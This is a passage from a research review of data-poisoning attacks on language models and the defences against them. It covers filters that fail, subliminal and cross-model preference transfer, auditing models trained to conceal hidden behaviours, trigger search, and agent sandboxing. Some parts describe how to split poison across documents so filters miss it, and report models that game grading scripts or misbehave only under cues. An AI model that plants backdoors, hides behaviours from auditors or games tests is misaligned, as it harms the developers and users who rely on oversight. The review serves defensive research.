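Chaudhari and colleagues succeeded with 10 poisoned examples, compared with 210, so the amount of poison does not explain the difference. The main reason is probably that their model did not have to combine information from different examples. Each poisoned trace already contained the recommendation and some discussion of the subject it was meant for. When the team joined the pieces with a linking phrase, the trace included the complete reasoning about a privacy question, though no privacy question appeared as a prompt. The attack shows that a model can carry such content over from the middle of a chemistry problem to a direct question about privacy, but not that it can join fragments from different examples.

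The clean answers also had different effects. Foerster and colleagues' data contained factorial questions, each followed by a detour and then the correct answer to the factorial question, which trained the model to recover on the problems meant to trigger the attack. In *Thought-Transfer*, the clean answers were all to chemistry or programming problems. No training example paired a privacy question with an answer that lacked the advertisement, so nothing trained the model to leave it out.

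Finally, the attacks were meant to produce different kinds of responses. The product attack succeeded if the response mentioned the product, and advice about privacy can recommend a VPN and still be good, whereas answering a question about factorials with Lucas numbers is wrong. In Chaudhari and colleagues' own results, attacks were also much less successful with false claims that contradict what the model learned in pretraining than with product recommendations.

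An attacker might therefore combine the two approaches by dividing an opinion or recommendation, instead of a mathematical error, among many examples. Foerster and colleagues illustrate this by splitting a call to cut immigration to major cities almost to zero into milder claims about wages, crowded public services, social tensions and voters' reactions. Each claim could appear in a different example and pass a check for logical consistency. They did not train a model on these claims, so it is unknown whether one would combine them and make the extreme recommendation.

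## Screening training data when no single document looks harmful

The filters that developers run on web text mostly check one document at a time. Such a filter will miss an extreme recommendation if someone divides it into mild claims and puts each in a different document.

### What a document filter can measure

Graf and colleagues tested standard web filters, which aren't designed to catch attackers. Developers usually train the quality filter, for instance, on proxies for quality such as resemblance to Wikipedia.

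A harm filter that scores each document separately gives a document the same score whatever else is in the corpus. A page that places the Merrow Festival on Tolvane is harmless unless another page contains a false claim about Tolvane. To block the combination by rejecting the first page, the filter would have to reject it even when the second page does not exist, along with every similar page about an event on an island. A better classifier would not help, because the first page does not show whether the second exists.

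Filters that look for unusual text can also miss poisoned examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples mixed with 100 poisoned ones. The researchers set the detectors to flag 2% of the examples, which was roughly the poisoned share, though a real defender would not know that figure. Most configurations found none of the poison.

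False alarms also matter more as the corpus grows. Suppose a billion web pages include 250 poisoned ones, which was enough for Souly and colleagues to plant a simple backdoor. A filter that wrongly flags 5% of clean pages would flag about 50 million clean pages and catch at most 250 poisoned ones. The developer could not check all the flagged pages by hand and would have to delete them or let them through.

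### Clean examples that activate poison

A developer might test a suspicious batch of data by fine-tuning a model on it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how this test can miss a backdoor.

Researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were lists of integers, so the data contained no German words. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists and asked it ordinary questions, it never answered in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael,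 and never when it did not.

The lists of numbers carry a statistical signal but, unlike the distances to City 50337, contain no facts to reason from. Presumably the German instruction slightly changes which numbers the model picks, and training on those numbers makes another copy of the same model slightly more likely to use German. Researchers call this subliminal learning, and in earlier work it occurred only when both models started from the same parameters. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about out-of-context reasoning, but it does show that the effect of a training example can depend on the other examples.

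The extra training that comes with more data does not explain the result. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as were used for the largest mixture still produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced German in at most 4.0% of replies. In datasets of 30,000 lists, German replies peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were. The effect also depended on the name, disappearing in all nine settings the researchers tried when they removed names from every example.

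In another experiment, the poison was a set of examples in which an assistant games the grading of a small task. Each example included an instruction that the assistant's only goal was to pass the grading script. Researchers sometimes add such instructions hoping that the model will associate gaming with the instruction and behave well when the instruction is absent. The clean examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks, with an ordinary assistant prompt.

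Clarke and colleagues then asked the models unrelated questions and had another model judge whether the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful in ways beyond gaming a test. Under the grading instruction, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time before training and 6.7% after training on the poisoned examples alone. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 15.7% under the grading instruction but was 4.5% under the ordinary prompt, so a developer who tested only the ordinary prompt would have missed the increase. The figures for the trained models are the highest rates reached during each run, and the effect is still much smaller than in the German experiment. A content filter could have caught these examples, since each one openly games its task.

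The clean data has to resemble the poison. When general instruction data replaced the clean number lists, the model produced no German. In the grading experiment, general instructions raised misalignment to only 9.7%, and mathematics word problems left it at 6.0%. An attacker who contributes to a shared dataset could easily meet this condition by copying the format of the other contributions, because the honest contributions would then serve as the contrasting clean data.

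### Why the contrast matters

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. In the poisoned lists, the task of continuing numbers always appears together with the name Michael, so a model could attribute the signal towards German to either. Let *t* be the share it attributes to the task and *g* the share it attributes to the trigger. On average, fitting the data amounts to minimising:

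*n*<sub>p</sub>(1 − *t* − *g*)² + (*a* + *q*·*n*<sub>c</sub>)*t*² + *c*·*g*²

Here *n*<sub>p</sub> and *n*<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. The clean examples contain the task without the signal, so they penalise a large *t*. The constants *a* and *c* penalise any change from the original model. The constant *a* is much smaller than *c* because the task is a far more prominent feature than a name, so a smaller adjustment produces the same effect.

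The value of *g* that minimises this expression is:

L = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*<sub>p</sub> + *c*/(*a* + *q*·*n*<sub>c</sub>))

Ordinary questions do not involve number lists, so only the trigger's share affects the answers to them. With *a* = 50, *c* = 1,500, *n*<sub>p</sub> = 5,000 and *q* = 1, the formula gives:

| Clean lists | *c*/*n*<sub>p</sub> | *c*/(*a* + *q*·*n*<sub>c</sub>) | L |
|---|---|---|---|
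| 0 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.76 |

With no clean lists, the task accounts for about 96% of the signal in the model and the name for 3%. With 100,000 clean lists, the task accounts for about 1% and the name for 76%.

The similarity between 0.76 and the measured 72.0% means little, because Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration and L is not a rate of German replies. The formula is more useful for explaining the general pattern. Unrelated data has a *q* of 0 and leaves L at 0.03. With only 500 poisoned lists, L cannot exceed 0.25 however many clean lists are added, which fits the finding that the attack needs a minimum amount of poison.

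Some of the formula's predictions are also wrong. For a dataset of fixed size with *q* = 1, it predicts the strongest effect when half the data is poisoned, but the experiment peaked at 30%. It implies that poison alone never works, but 50,000 poisoned lists were enough to make Gemma-3-4b answer Michael in German without any clean data. The formula also doesn't explain why the effect vanished in Gemma when the researchers replaced the usual optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters, with a simpler one.

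These experiments fine-tuned small models, and nobody has tested the effect in pretraining. It may not survive there, because extra clean data began to weaken the backdoor once a training batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. A developer who tests fine-tuning data by training on it should at least mix in clean examples in the same format, but would still have to guess the trigger.

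### Poison that a fully informed filter misses

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether a defender who already knows about an attack can filter it out. They gave Gemma-3-12B the prompts from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 general instructions, and told it to answer as briefly as possible and to love a target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom).

They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 search patterns for the target. A language model rated each remaining answer three times, and the researchers discarded any in which it detected even slight positive sentiment towards the target. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. For example, one answer explained what an API is with only the words "A software intermediary."

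After training on these answers, other models often named the target when asked for their favourite religion, leader or country. Unlike earlier subliminal learning, the effect carried over between model families, from Gemma to GPT-4.1 and OLMo.

The researchers tested 11 defences, including a baseline that deleted a random tenth of the data. Others compared word frequencies with those of clean data, had a language model judge each example, or had a language model paraphrase every answer. In the strongest versions, the defender knew the target and the method. These filters worked against more ordinary poison. Basic versions of the word-frequency filter and the judge found every example in a standard backdoor dataset. A judge given the codebook also removed all 1,035 examples that hid information in innocent-looking answers to multiple-choice questions, without removing any clean ones.

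Against *Phantom Transfer*, neither the word-frequency filter nor the judge found more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples in any dataset. That is similar to the rate of false alarms on clean data, which was 3.6% for the basic word-frequency filter and 7.8% for the basic judge. The table shows how often models trained on the defended data named the target:

| Target | GPT-4.1, random tenth removed | GPT-4.1, informed judge | GPT-4.1, paraphrased | GPT-4.1 Mini, random tenth removed | GPT-4.1 Mini, informed judge | GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrased |
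|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which fairly describes the judge's effect in most cases, but paraphrasing cut the attack's effect by more than half in several. Paraphrasing still did not reliably stop the attack, and the rate for the United Kingdom in GPT-4.1 Mini went up. The researchers could not afford enough runs to test individual differences for significance.

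They also trained a classifier on actual poisoned examples for all four targets, which no real defender would have. Removing everything it flagged stopped the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 Mini completely but left the others at 34% to 56%.

It is unclear what in the text carries the preference. One answer that the informed judge removed listed party supplies, including "bin liners", a British term. Paraphrasing changed this to "trash bags", yet models trained on the paraphrased data still favoured the United Kingdom. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn common associations in pretraining between the target and subtle patterns of wording and framing. But when the researchers pushed the teacher model's internal activity towards a target, its answers praised the target openly and transferred the preference less well.

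In the main tests, every training example was poisoned. This matters because the attack's strength depended on the share of examples that were poisoned. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. Clean data probably weakens this attack because the preference has no trigger, so ordinary answers teach the model not to express it.

The researchers also built a version with a trigger, using 25,000 clean examples and 25,000 poisoned ones. For the poisoned examples, a model told to love Reagan reworded the prompts and a model told to love Catholicism answered them. Models trained on this mixture named Catholicism more often when the question mentioned Reagan, even after the informed judge filtered the data or another model paraphrased it. The reverse combination worked much less well.

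Someone who posts on the web could not supply half of a pretraining corpus, so this attack mainly threatens people who fine-tune on outside datasets. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice the poison. If neither people nor filters can find it in the text, a developer has to rely more on knowing who supplied the data.

### Whether models discount doubtful sources

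A model might partly protect itself by learning less from unreliable sources. Berglund and colleagues tested this in Experiment 2. They wrote descriptions of 60 invented chatbots and attributed each to one of two fictitious outlets, TechNews or BusinessNews, which disagreed about what the chatbots did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained descriptions without a source, which agreed with one outlet or the other. They then asked GPT-3 about the other 20.

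When the unattributed descriptions always agreed with TechNews, GPT-3 gave the TechNews version for 98% of the remaining chatbots. This fell to 92% when they agreed with TechNews 75% of the time, and to 60% when they favoured neither outlet. The model had learned from the rest of its training data which outlet was more reliable. But this test only required it to recall what a chatbot did, and early experiments in which it had to act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

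In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) looked at whether this trust affects what a model learns later. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about them. Separate documents linked each alias to a name, and each document began with one of two random strings. The link was always right after one string and always wrong after the other.

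The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. Afterwards, it was better at answering questions about the aliases whose definitions began with the reliable string, although nothing in the second stage had rewarded it for treating the strings differently. The effect was small and was shown only on artificial data. It became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters, and it grew with model size.

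Two of the details would encourage an attacker. When the reliable string was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed its occasional false definitions more than the other string's occasional true ones. An attacker could therefore gain a lot by getting one false statement into a trusted source. In one test, the model also learned definitions that began with a string it had never seen before even better than those with the reliable string, and the researchers could not explain why. If models treat websites in the same way, a new site would not start at a disadvantage.

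Slocum and colleagues found little sign that models discount doubtful sources in more realistic text. They rewrote their synthetic documents to attribute the false claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody. The choice of source made no clear difference to how strongly the model adopted the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain.

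A difference in the training data could explain why these results conflict. In the experiments where models learned which sources to trust, other training examples showed which source was right. All of Slocum and colleagues' documents supported the same false claim, so the model would have had to rely on what it had learned about real institutions in pretraining, and that knowledge apparently had little effect. *The SMeL Test* (2025) offers a possible reason. Developers pretrain models on unlabeled documents from many sources, so a model has to tell the sources apart mainly by style, which an attacker can imitate.

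Even an explicit warning in a document may not stop a model from learning its false claims. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B on documents that made false claims and stated that the claims were false. The average rate of belief rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, almost as high as the 92.4% for documents without the warnings. Models also learned the claims as true when the documents labelled them as fiction. According to *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the beliefs also persisted when the documents appeared to come from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. Adding specific corrections reduced belief to 39.9%.

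The models mostly learned correctly when the denial was part of the claim itself, as in a sentence saying that a singer did not win a race. In informal experiments, the forum user gabeorosan found that attributing a document to a known fiction author also reduced belief significantly, as did a credible expert's rebuttal. The wording of a warning matters, but a developer could not make a suspicious page safe just by adding a note that it may be false.

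A model can still prefer credible sources when it compares them in a prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 13 open models gave more weight to governments and newspapers than to individuals and social media. Repeating a claim from the less credible sources was enough to reverse that preference. The study tested reasoning in context, but repetition would be easy for a poisoner, who has to publish many documents anyway.

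### Rules about where text comes from

Developers could give models the labels they currently lack by putting each document's web address in front of it during pretraining. Researchers have tested this as a way to train more efficiently. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), models trained with web addresses or detailed quality scores performed as well after 60 billion tokens as a model trained without them did after 100 billion. The labels would therefore cost a developer little, but the study did not test them as a defence against poisoning.

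Source labels might even create a new problem, because a label appears on poisoned documents and is missing from clean ones, like the name Michael in the number lists. Clarke and colleagues suggest the opposite of labelling: removing or standardising features that identify the source before mixing datasets. On the other hand, if a model learned to associate the bad behaviour with the label of one obscure website, it might behave normally whenever the label was absent. Nobody has tested which effect would be stronger.

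A stricter rule would admit text only from approved websites. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that the largest 2% of web sources supply 65.1% of the data in DCLM, an open pretraining dataset. A developer who reviewed only those sources and dropped the rest would lose about a third of the corpus, including most small specialist sites. Large sites are not necessarily safe either, since many publish text from their users.

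Graf and colleagues propose narrower limits on anonymous text, none of which they tested:

- Developers could strip comments from web pages or filter them separately from the main text.
- They could give less weight to pages that let people post without an account.
- They could compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added user text as riskier.

Stripping comments looks the most practical. Few pages have comments, so most of the corpus would be unaffected, though the developer would lose some useful answers and corrections. Comparing crawls would require storing and matching several copies of each page, and would miss any comment posted before the first copy was made. Website owners could also help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people can post. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could reach many of them.

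These measures would make it harder to post poison in comments, but an attacker can still publish on their own website. The manual pages and changelogs that Hu and colleagues used to describe their backdoor would look more natural there than under a news article. Provenance rules are more practical for fine-tuning data, where a developer deals with fewer suppliers and can refuse a dataset of unknown origin.

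### Reading documents in groups

Since the harm comes from a combination of documents, a filter could examine them together. Researchers have tested versions of this idea on data that is easier to organise than web text. *SCR* (2026) describes a method for data sorted into labelled classes. The method measures how samples differ from clean references and checks whether samples in the same class differ in a shared direction. If the shared shift is unusually strong, the method scores each sample in that class by how far the sample lies along that direction.

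*TraceGuard* (2026) compares samples with one another in datasets of captioned images. A standard score of how well each image matched its caption found at most 13% of the poison in four of the five attacks tested, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean samples. Measures based on relationships between samples separated the successful poison from clean data in all five attacks, and they separated more effective poison more clearly.

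Group methods have done badly against *Phantom Transfer*. Four of the defences that Draganov and colleagues tested turn each example into a list of numbers and look for unusual clusters or outliers. GPT-4.1 Mini trained on the filtered data still named the target 30% to 82% of the time, depending on the method and target. An outlier detector needs a clean majority to compare with, and these datasets had none. Such methods may therefore work better against a small amount of poison in a large corpus.

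For web text, the first difficulty is deciding which documents to read together. A billion documents form about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> pairs, far too many to check, and some attacks need more than two documents. It would take less computation to index rare names and web addresses, then have a language model read the documents that share one. The two pages about Tolvane would fall into one group, because an attacker who invents a bridge entity has to mention it in both. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents, which share the attacker's web address, would form another. No study described here has tested this on a pretraining corpus, and many legitimate documents about new products would form similar groups.

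An attacker could avoid the index by linking the two facts through a well-known entity. If one planted page places the Merrow Festival in Iceland, thousands of genuine pages about Iceland's currency already supply the second fact, so there is no second poisoned document to find.

A reviewer who has gathered the right documents still has to work out what a model would learn from them. GPT-3.5 could not do this with the documents about City 50337, although a current model that reasons in writing would probably do better. Graham and colleagues' economics answers are harder to screen. A reviewer who read all of them could see that they leaned right or left but would have no obvious reason to expect training on them to change a model's views on criminal justice.

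## Finding or blocking the planted behaviour after training

Once poisoned data has passed the filters and its effect has survived clean post-training, the developer has to look for the planted behaviour in the model, usually without knowing the trigger.

### Asking the model about its rules

An auditor might learn more by asking the model what rules it follows. A model trained on demonstration poison learns to produce an output after a cue, but may be unable to describe that behaviour. The risk-taking model trained by Wang, Engels and colleagues, for example, could not report its own backdoor. Declarative poison, by contrast, states the rule in words that the model can repeat. Berglund and colleagues' models recalled the chatbots' descriptions far better than they acted on them, so an auditor might even uncover a rule that the model does not yet follow reliably.

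*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this idea. The researchers gave each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it. The other half learned it from 40,000 synthetic documents describing evaluations in which a fictitious model had shown it. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit to the behaviour.

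An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. It could always chat with the model and set its instructions, and the researchers gave it one further tool at a time. These are some of the results:

| Added tool | Access needed beyond chat | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | None | 30.9% |
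| Choosing the first words of the model's reply | Control over the start of the reply | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | Control over the chat template | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text | Prompts without a chat template | 58.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | The model's internal activity | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second model to write many varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the tools helped no more than ordinary chat.

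The models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations, and they admitted their behaviour more readily. When the agent could use plain-text continuation, it succeeded in 86.6% of investigations of the document-trained models, or 82.6% after the stronger of two kinds of concealment training. The tool helped much less with the demonstration-trained models. These results support the idea that declarative poison is easier to elicit, although the concealment training included some demonstrations for every model.

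An outsider who only publishes text cannot put a model through concealment training. Before that training, Sheshadri and colleagues' models often revealed their behaviour when asked, so direct questions should expose a poisoned model more easily. Open-ended prompts may work less well. A model fine-tuned on 40,000 documents about one subject will readily generate more of them, but a pretrained model was trained on so much other text that an open-ended prompt may never bring up a few thousand poisoned pages.

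Most of the 14 behaviours had no narrow trigger, but one was to give only positive feedback to users who said they were Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When it had the model write user messages, some of the users in them claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 with one trained on demonstrations. The same method might expose a backdoor that responds to a company's name, like the one Hu and colleagues planted, but *AuditBench* did not include backdoors planted in pretraining.

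Auditing agents' results also vary a lot from run to run. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts, partly because it stuck to early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

A developer with access to the weights can instead train the model to describe itself. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a small LoRA add-on on a collection of models whose implanted behaviours are known. The add-on is meant to make a new model report its hidden behaviour when attached to it. It drew at least some correct reports from 50 of the 56 *AuditBench* models, which include those trained on documents. But in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), the adapter's report rate ranged from zero to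 100% across eight other fine-tuned models, one of which was a control with nothing to report.

Splitting a rule between documents would make these audits harder, because the complete rule never appears in the training data. If an auditor asked about the Merrow Festival, the model would output that the festival is on Tolvane, which would not alarm the auditor.

### Correct answers that hide a changed decision

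An auditor looking for concealment may miss an implanted belief, because the model will state it openly. Asking the model to find the error may not help either. When Slocum and colleagues asked their fine-tuned models what was wrong in passages based on the implanted claims, the models usually missed the falsehoods, except in the least plausible cases.

A correct answer does not show that the model is free of planted behaviour either. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) fine-tuned models on plain false statements, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. They then had the models supply the clues in a guessing game. Eight cards each show a city, and the model answers seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers. The model never sees the full set of cards and does not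 write out any reasoning.

After training on 1,000 false statements per country, eight models preferred the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct questions. In a game, their answers led to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the answers of models trained on true statements. An auditor who relied on direct questions would have overestimated how much the training affected their answers in the game.

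With half as many statements in training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when tested directly. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 12 of the 18 games in which the choice switched from the true capital to the false one. The training had greatly reduced the model's preference for the truth without reversing it, so a test that records only the preferred answer would not detect the change.

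Tian and Rizoiu saw something similar with real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and 24 of them were charged with allegedly lighting fires on purpose. Models trained on the posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, while models trained on neutral text did so in 1 of 36. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the figure 183, so an auditor who searched for that number would have missed the other eight.

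These tests do use declarative falsehoods, although the researchers added them in later training and each false statement was complete in itself.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

If questioning fails, a defender who has the model's weights can search for the trigger directly. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test such searches. They assumed the defender knows what bad behaviour to look for but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model.

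Three methods used gradients to search for text that brought out the behaviour, but none recovered the planted trigger. The strings they found made the model misbehave for other reasons, as such strings can with unpoisoned models. A cruder method worked wherever the backdoor was effective. The researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate.

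A real defender cannot be sure that the list includes the trigger. One sweep takes about 3.6 million prompts, and the same tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, so the method soon becomes impractical for longer triggers. It also requires a strong backdoor, and the one that Hu and colleagues planted with a rare string was not strong.

The *ToxScreen* models learned their backdoors from demonstrations, which usually made up 10% of the fine-tuning data, so these results apply to ordinary backdoors. But Hughes and colleagues found that some poisoned models became unusually easy to push into misbehaving, a warning sign that a defender could notice without ever finding the trigger.

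### Tracing an output to its documents

Suppose a user reports that an agent has run a strange command. The developer now knows the payload and wants to find the documents responsible. Influence functions estimate how the model's output would change if one document had been missing from its training. Computing this exactly would mean retraining the model once for every document. The approximation is:

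influence(document, output) = *g*(output)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · *g*(document)

Here *g* is the gradient, as in *Winter Soldier*. *H* is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the training error curves around the finished model. Its inverse corrects for some parameters moving more easily than others. A document scores highly if training on it moved the model in the direction that makes the output more likely.

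For a large model, *H* is too big to invert, so researchers approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first paper to apply the method to large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters. It analysed pretrained models, so its results concern where a response first came from rather than why the finished assistant gives it.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether the highest-scoring documents are the relevant ones. They trained small models with and without the sentences that supported a fact, and kept the facts that the models learned only with those sentences. They then tested whether three versions of the method could find them. At best, 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. In the models trained on Wikipedia, the most consistent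 version mostly returned sentences that mentioned only one half.

Tracing with influence functions would probably work better for a planted command, because no genuine pages mention an invented web address. But a developer who knows the address can search the corpus for it. Influence functions would be most useful when the planted documents share no telltale string, but they face a more basic problem in that case.

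If 2,500 documents state the same rule, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so the method estimates an effect close to zero for each. The distances that identified City 50337 as Paris would be just as hard to trace, since each contributed only a little evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the method tends to miss the effects of groups of examples, and they deliberately chose properties that should depend on particular examples. Their experiment therefore does not cover group effects, which matter most for distributed poison, and they did not test any poison.

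Even a perfectly accurate measure of influence could mislead the developer by pointing to data from honest contributors. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment with lists of numbers, the German backdoor appeared only after they added clean lists, so removing those lists would remove the backdoor.

Tracing may be more useful against *Winter Soldier*, because the gradient of its gibberish resembles that of the secret response. The simplest influence functions ignore *H* and rank documents by almost the same measure of similarity. A defender who had seen the secret response could therefore search for the property that made the poison work, though Sindlinger and colleagues did not try this.

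A developer who found the planted documents would still have to repair the model. In the Wikipedia experiment, the full model had learned about 660 of the facts tested. A model trained without the supporting sentences still got about 400 of these right, perhaps because other text made the answers easy to guess. A claim about an invented product would have less support in other text, so removing its documents and retraining should work better, but few developers would repeat a large pretraining run to test this.

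### Mitigations that leave the behaviour under a cue

A developer will more often try to train the bad behaviour out. The model may then behave well in every test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the poisoned data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues studied this in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), using models fine-tuned on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. Such models often become harmful in unrelated ways, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

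One proposed remedy is to mix good examples into the training data. The researchers combined the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the models general questions unrelated to programming. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. But when the researchers asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python text, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, even with only 20% insecure code in the training data.

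Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but with the Python instruction they fell only to 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it. A developer who ran only the standard test would miss this small remainder.

The third remedy is inoculation prompting, the technique behind the grading instruction in Clarke and colleagues' experiment. Each bad training example is given an instruction that requests the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction could become a trigger. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under such an instruction, then asked it unrelated questions. With the instruction present, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself.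 In the insecure-code experiment, even harmless instructions, such as one asking the model to be truthful, triggered misaligned answers.

An attacker may therefore not need to design a trigger, because the developer's good data can teach the model to confine the bad behaviour to prompts that look like the bad data. However, all these experiments used demonstrations. Declarative poison might behave differently, since a changelog or manual page looks nothing like a user's request. The closest evidence comes from the documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking. Supervised training suppressed their effect, but it returned during reinforcement learning.

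### Whether correcting documents remove a belief

If the developer knows what the poison claimed, a more direct remedy is to train the model on the truth. Tian and Rizoiu compared this with further training that left out the false statements. Leaving them out did not help. After 2,048 training steps on text that did not mention the countries concerned, the model gave a false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121.

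Training on true statements for the same number of steps corrected the answers but did not always repair the decisions. In one version of the experiment, the original poison had replaced the true statements in the training data. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons, but in the game they picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than choosing one of the eight at random. Clean models given the same correction picked the right card 88.4% of the time.

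After correction, the models stated the right capital but could not use it in the game. Their answers to the game's questions were almost uninformative, since they said "true" about half the time whatever the right answer was. The game selected the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so the models had not kept the false belief.

In the other version of the experiment, the false statements appeared alongside the true ones. This is closer to a web attack, because an attacker can add false pages but cannot delete the true ones. Here correction restored the right answer in 98.8% of comparisons. Accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%, and the corrected models were sometimes better and sometimes worse than clean ones. Correction may work reasonably well against this kind of poison, but the researchers tested it in detail on only one model, with three runs per condition. Their experiments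 with other models were hard to interpret because correction also made clean copies' decisions worse.

The choice of correcting examples also matters. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026), a model had learned that "at most 9" excludes 9. The researchers corrected it using only cases where this belief gave the wrong answer, so every list it counted from included the limit. In all four runs, the model then began counting too many values when the list didn't include the limit. It had apparently learned to include the next value up, which also gave the right answer in every correcting example. Adding cases the model already handled correctly might have prevented this.

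Unlike a false capital, a planted rule about an invented installer has no obvious true counterpart, so the developer would have to write documents describing the proper procedure. Merely denying the rule could backfire, since Mayne and colleagues found that models often learn a false claim from documents that label it false. A developer also cannot write corrections for a rule that nobody has found, and none of these experiments involved trying to correct a backdoor.

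### Limiting what an agent may do

The developer can prevent some harm without finding the poison. Whatever the trigger, an agent has to run a command to damage a computer, and the software around the model can check or refuse that command. Hu and colleagues consider this more practical than trying to guarantee clean data. They did not test it on their poisoned agents, so the following describes how the measures should work against the command those agents learned, which downloads and runs a script.

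- **Least privilege** gives the agent only the permissions its task requires. The script might still run, but it could not read passwords or change files outside the agent's reach.
- **Isolation** runs the agent in a sandbox, separated from the rest of the computer. If the sandbox has no internet access, the download fails.
- **An allow-list** permits only approved commands or servers. It would block the attacker's server unless outsiders can upload files to an approved one.
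- **Human confirmation** stops the agent before a risky action and asks the user to approve it.

Hu and colleagues also suggest a classifier that screens each command before the agent runs it. Unlike the other measures, the classifier has to recognise harmful commands, and a script from an unfamiliar server may look like any other installation.

Human confirmation has the same weakness. A user who has asked for help setting something up will expect an installation command, and somebody who approves dozens of commands a day may not check the web address in one of them. Isolation does not depend on anybody's attention, but many useful tasks require the internet or access to real files, and each permission the developer grants increases the harm a planted command can do.

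These limits should work equally well whether the model learned the command from a demonstration, a description or two facts on separate websites, because they act only on the command. They are much weaker when the harm is in the content of the agent's work. A coding agent that inserts a subtle security flaw is writing to a file it has permission to change, and the flaw does damage after someone takes the code out of the sandbox.

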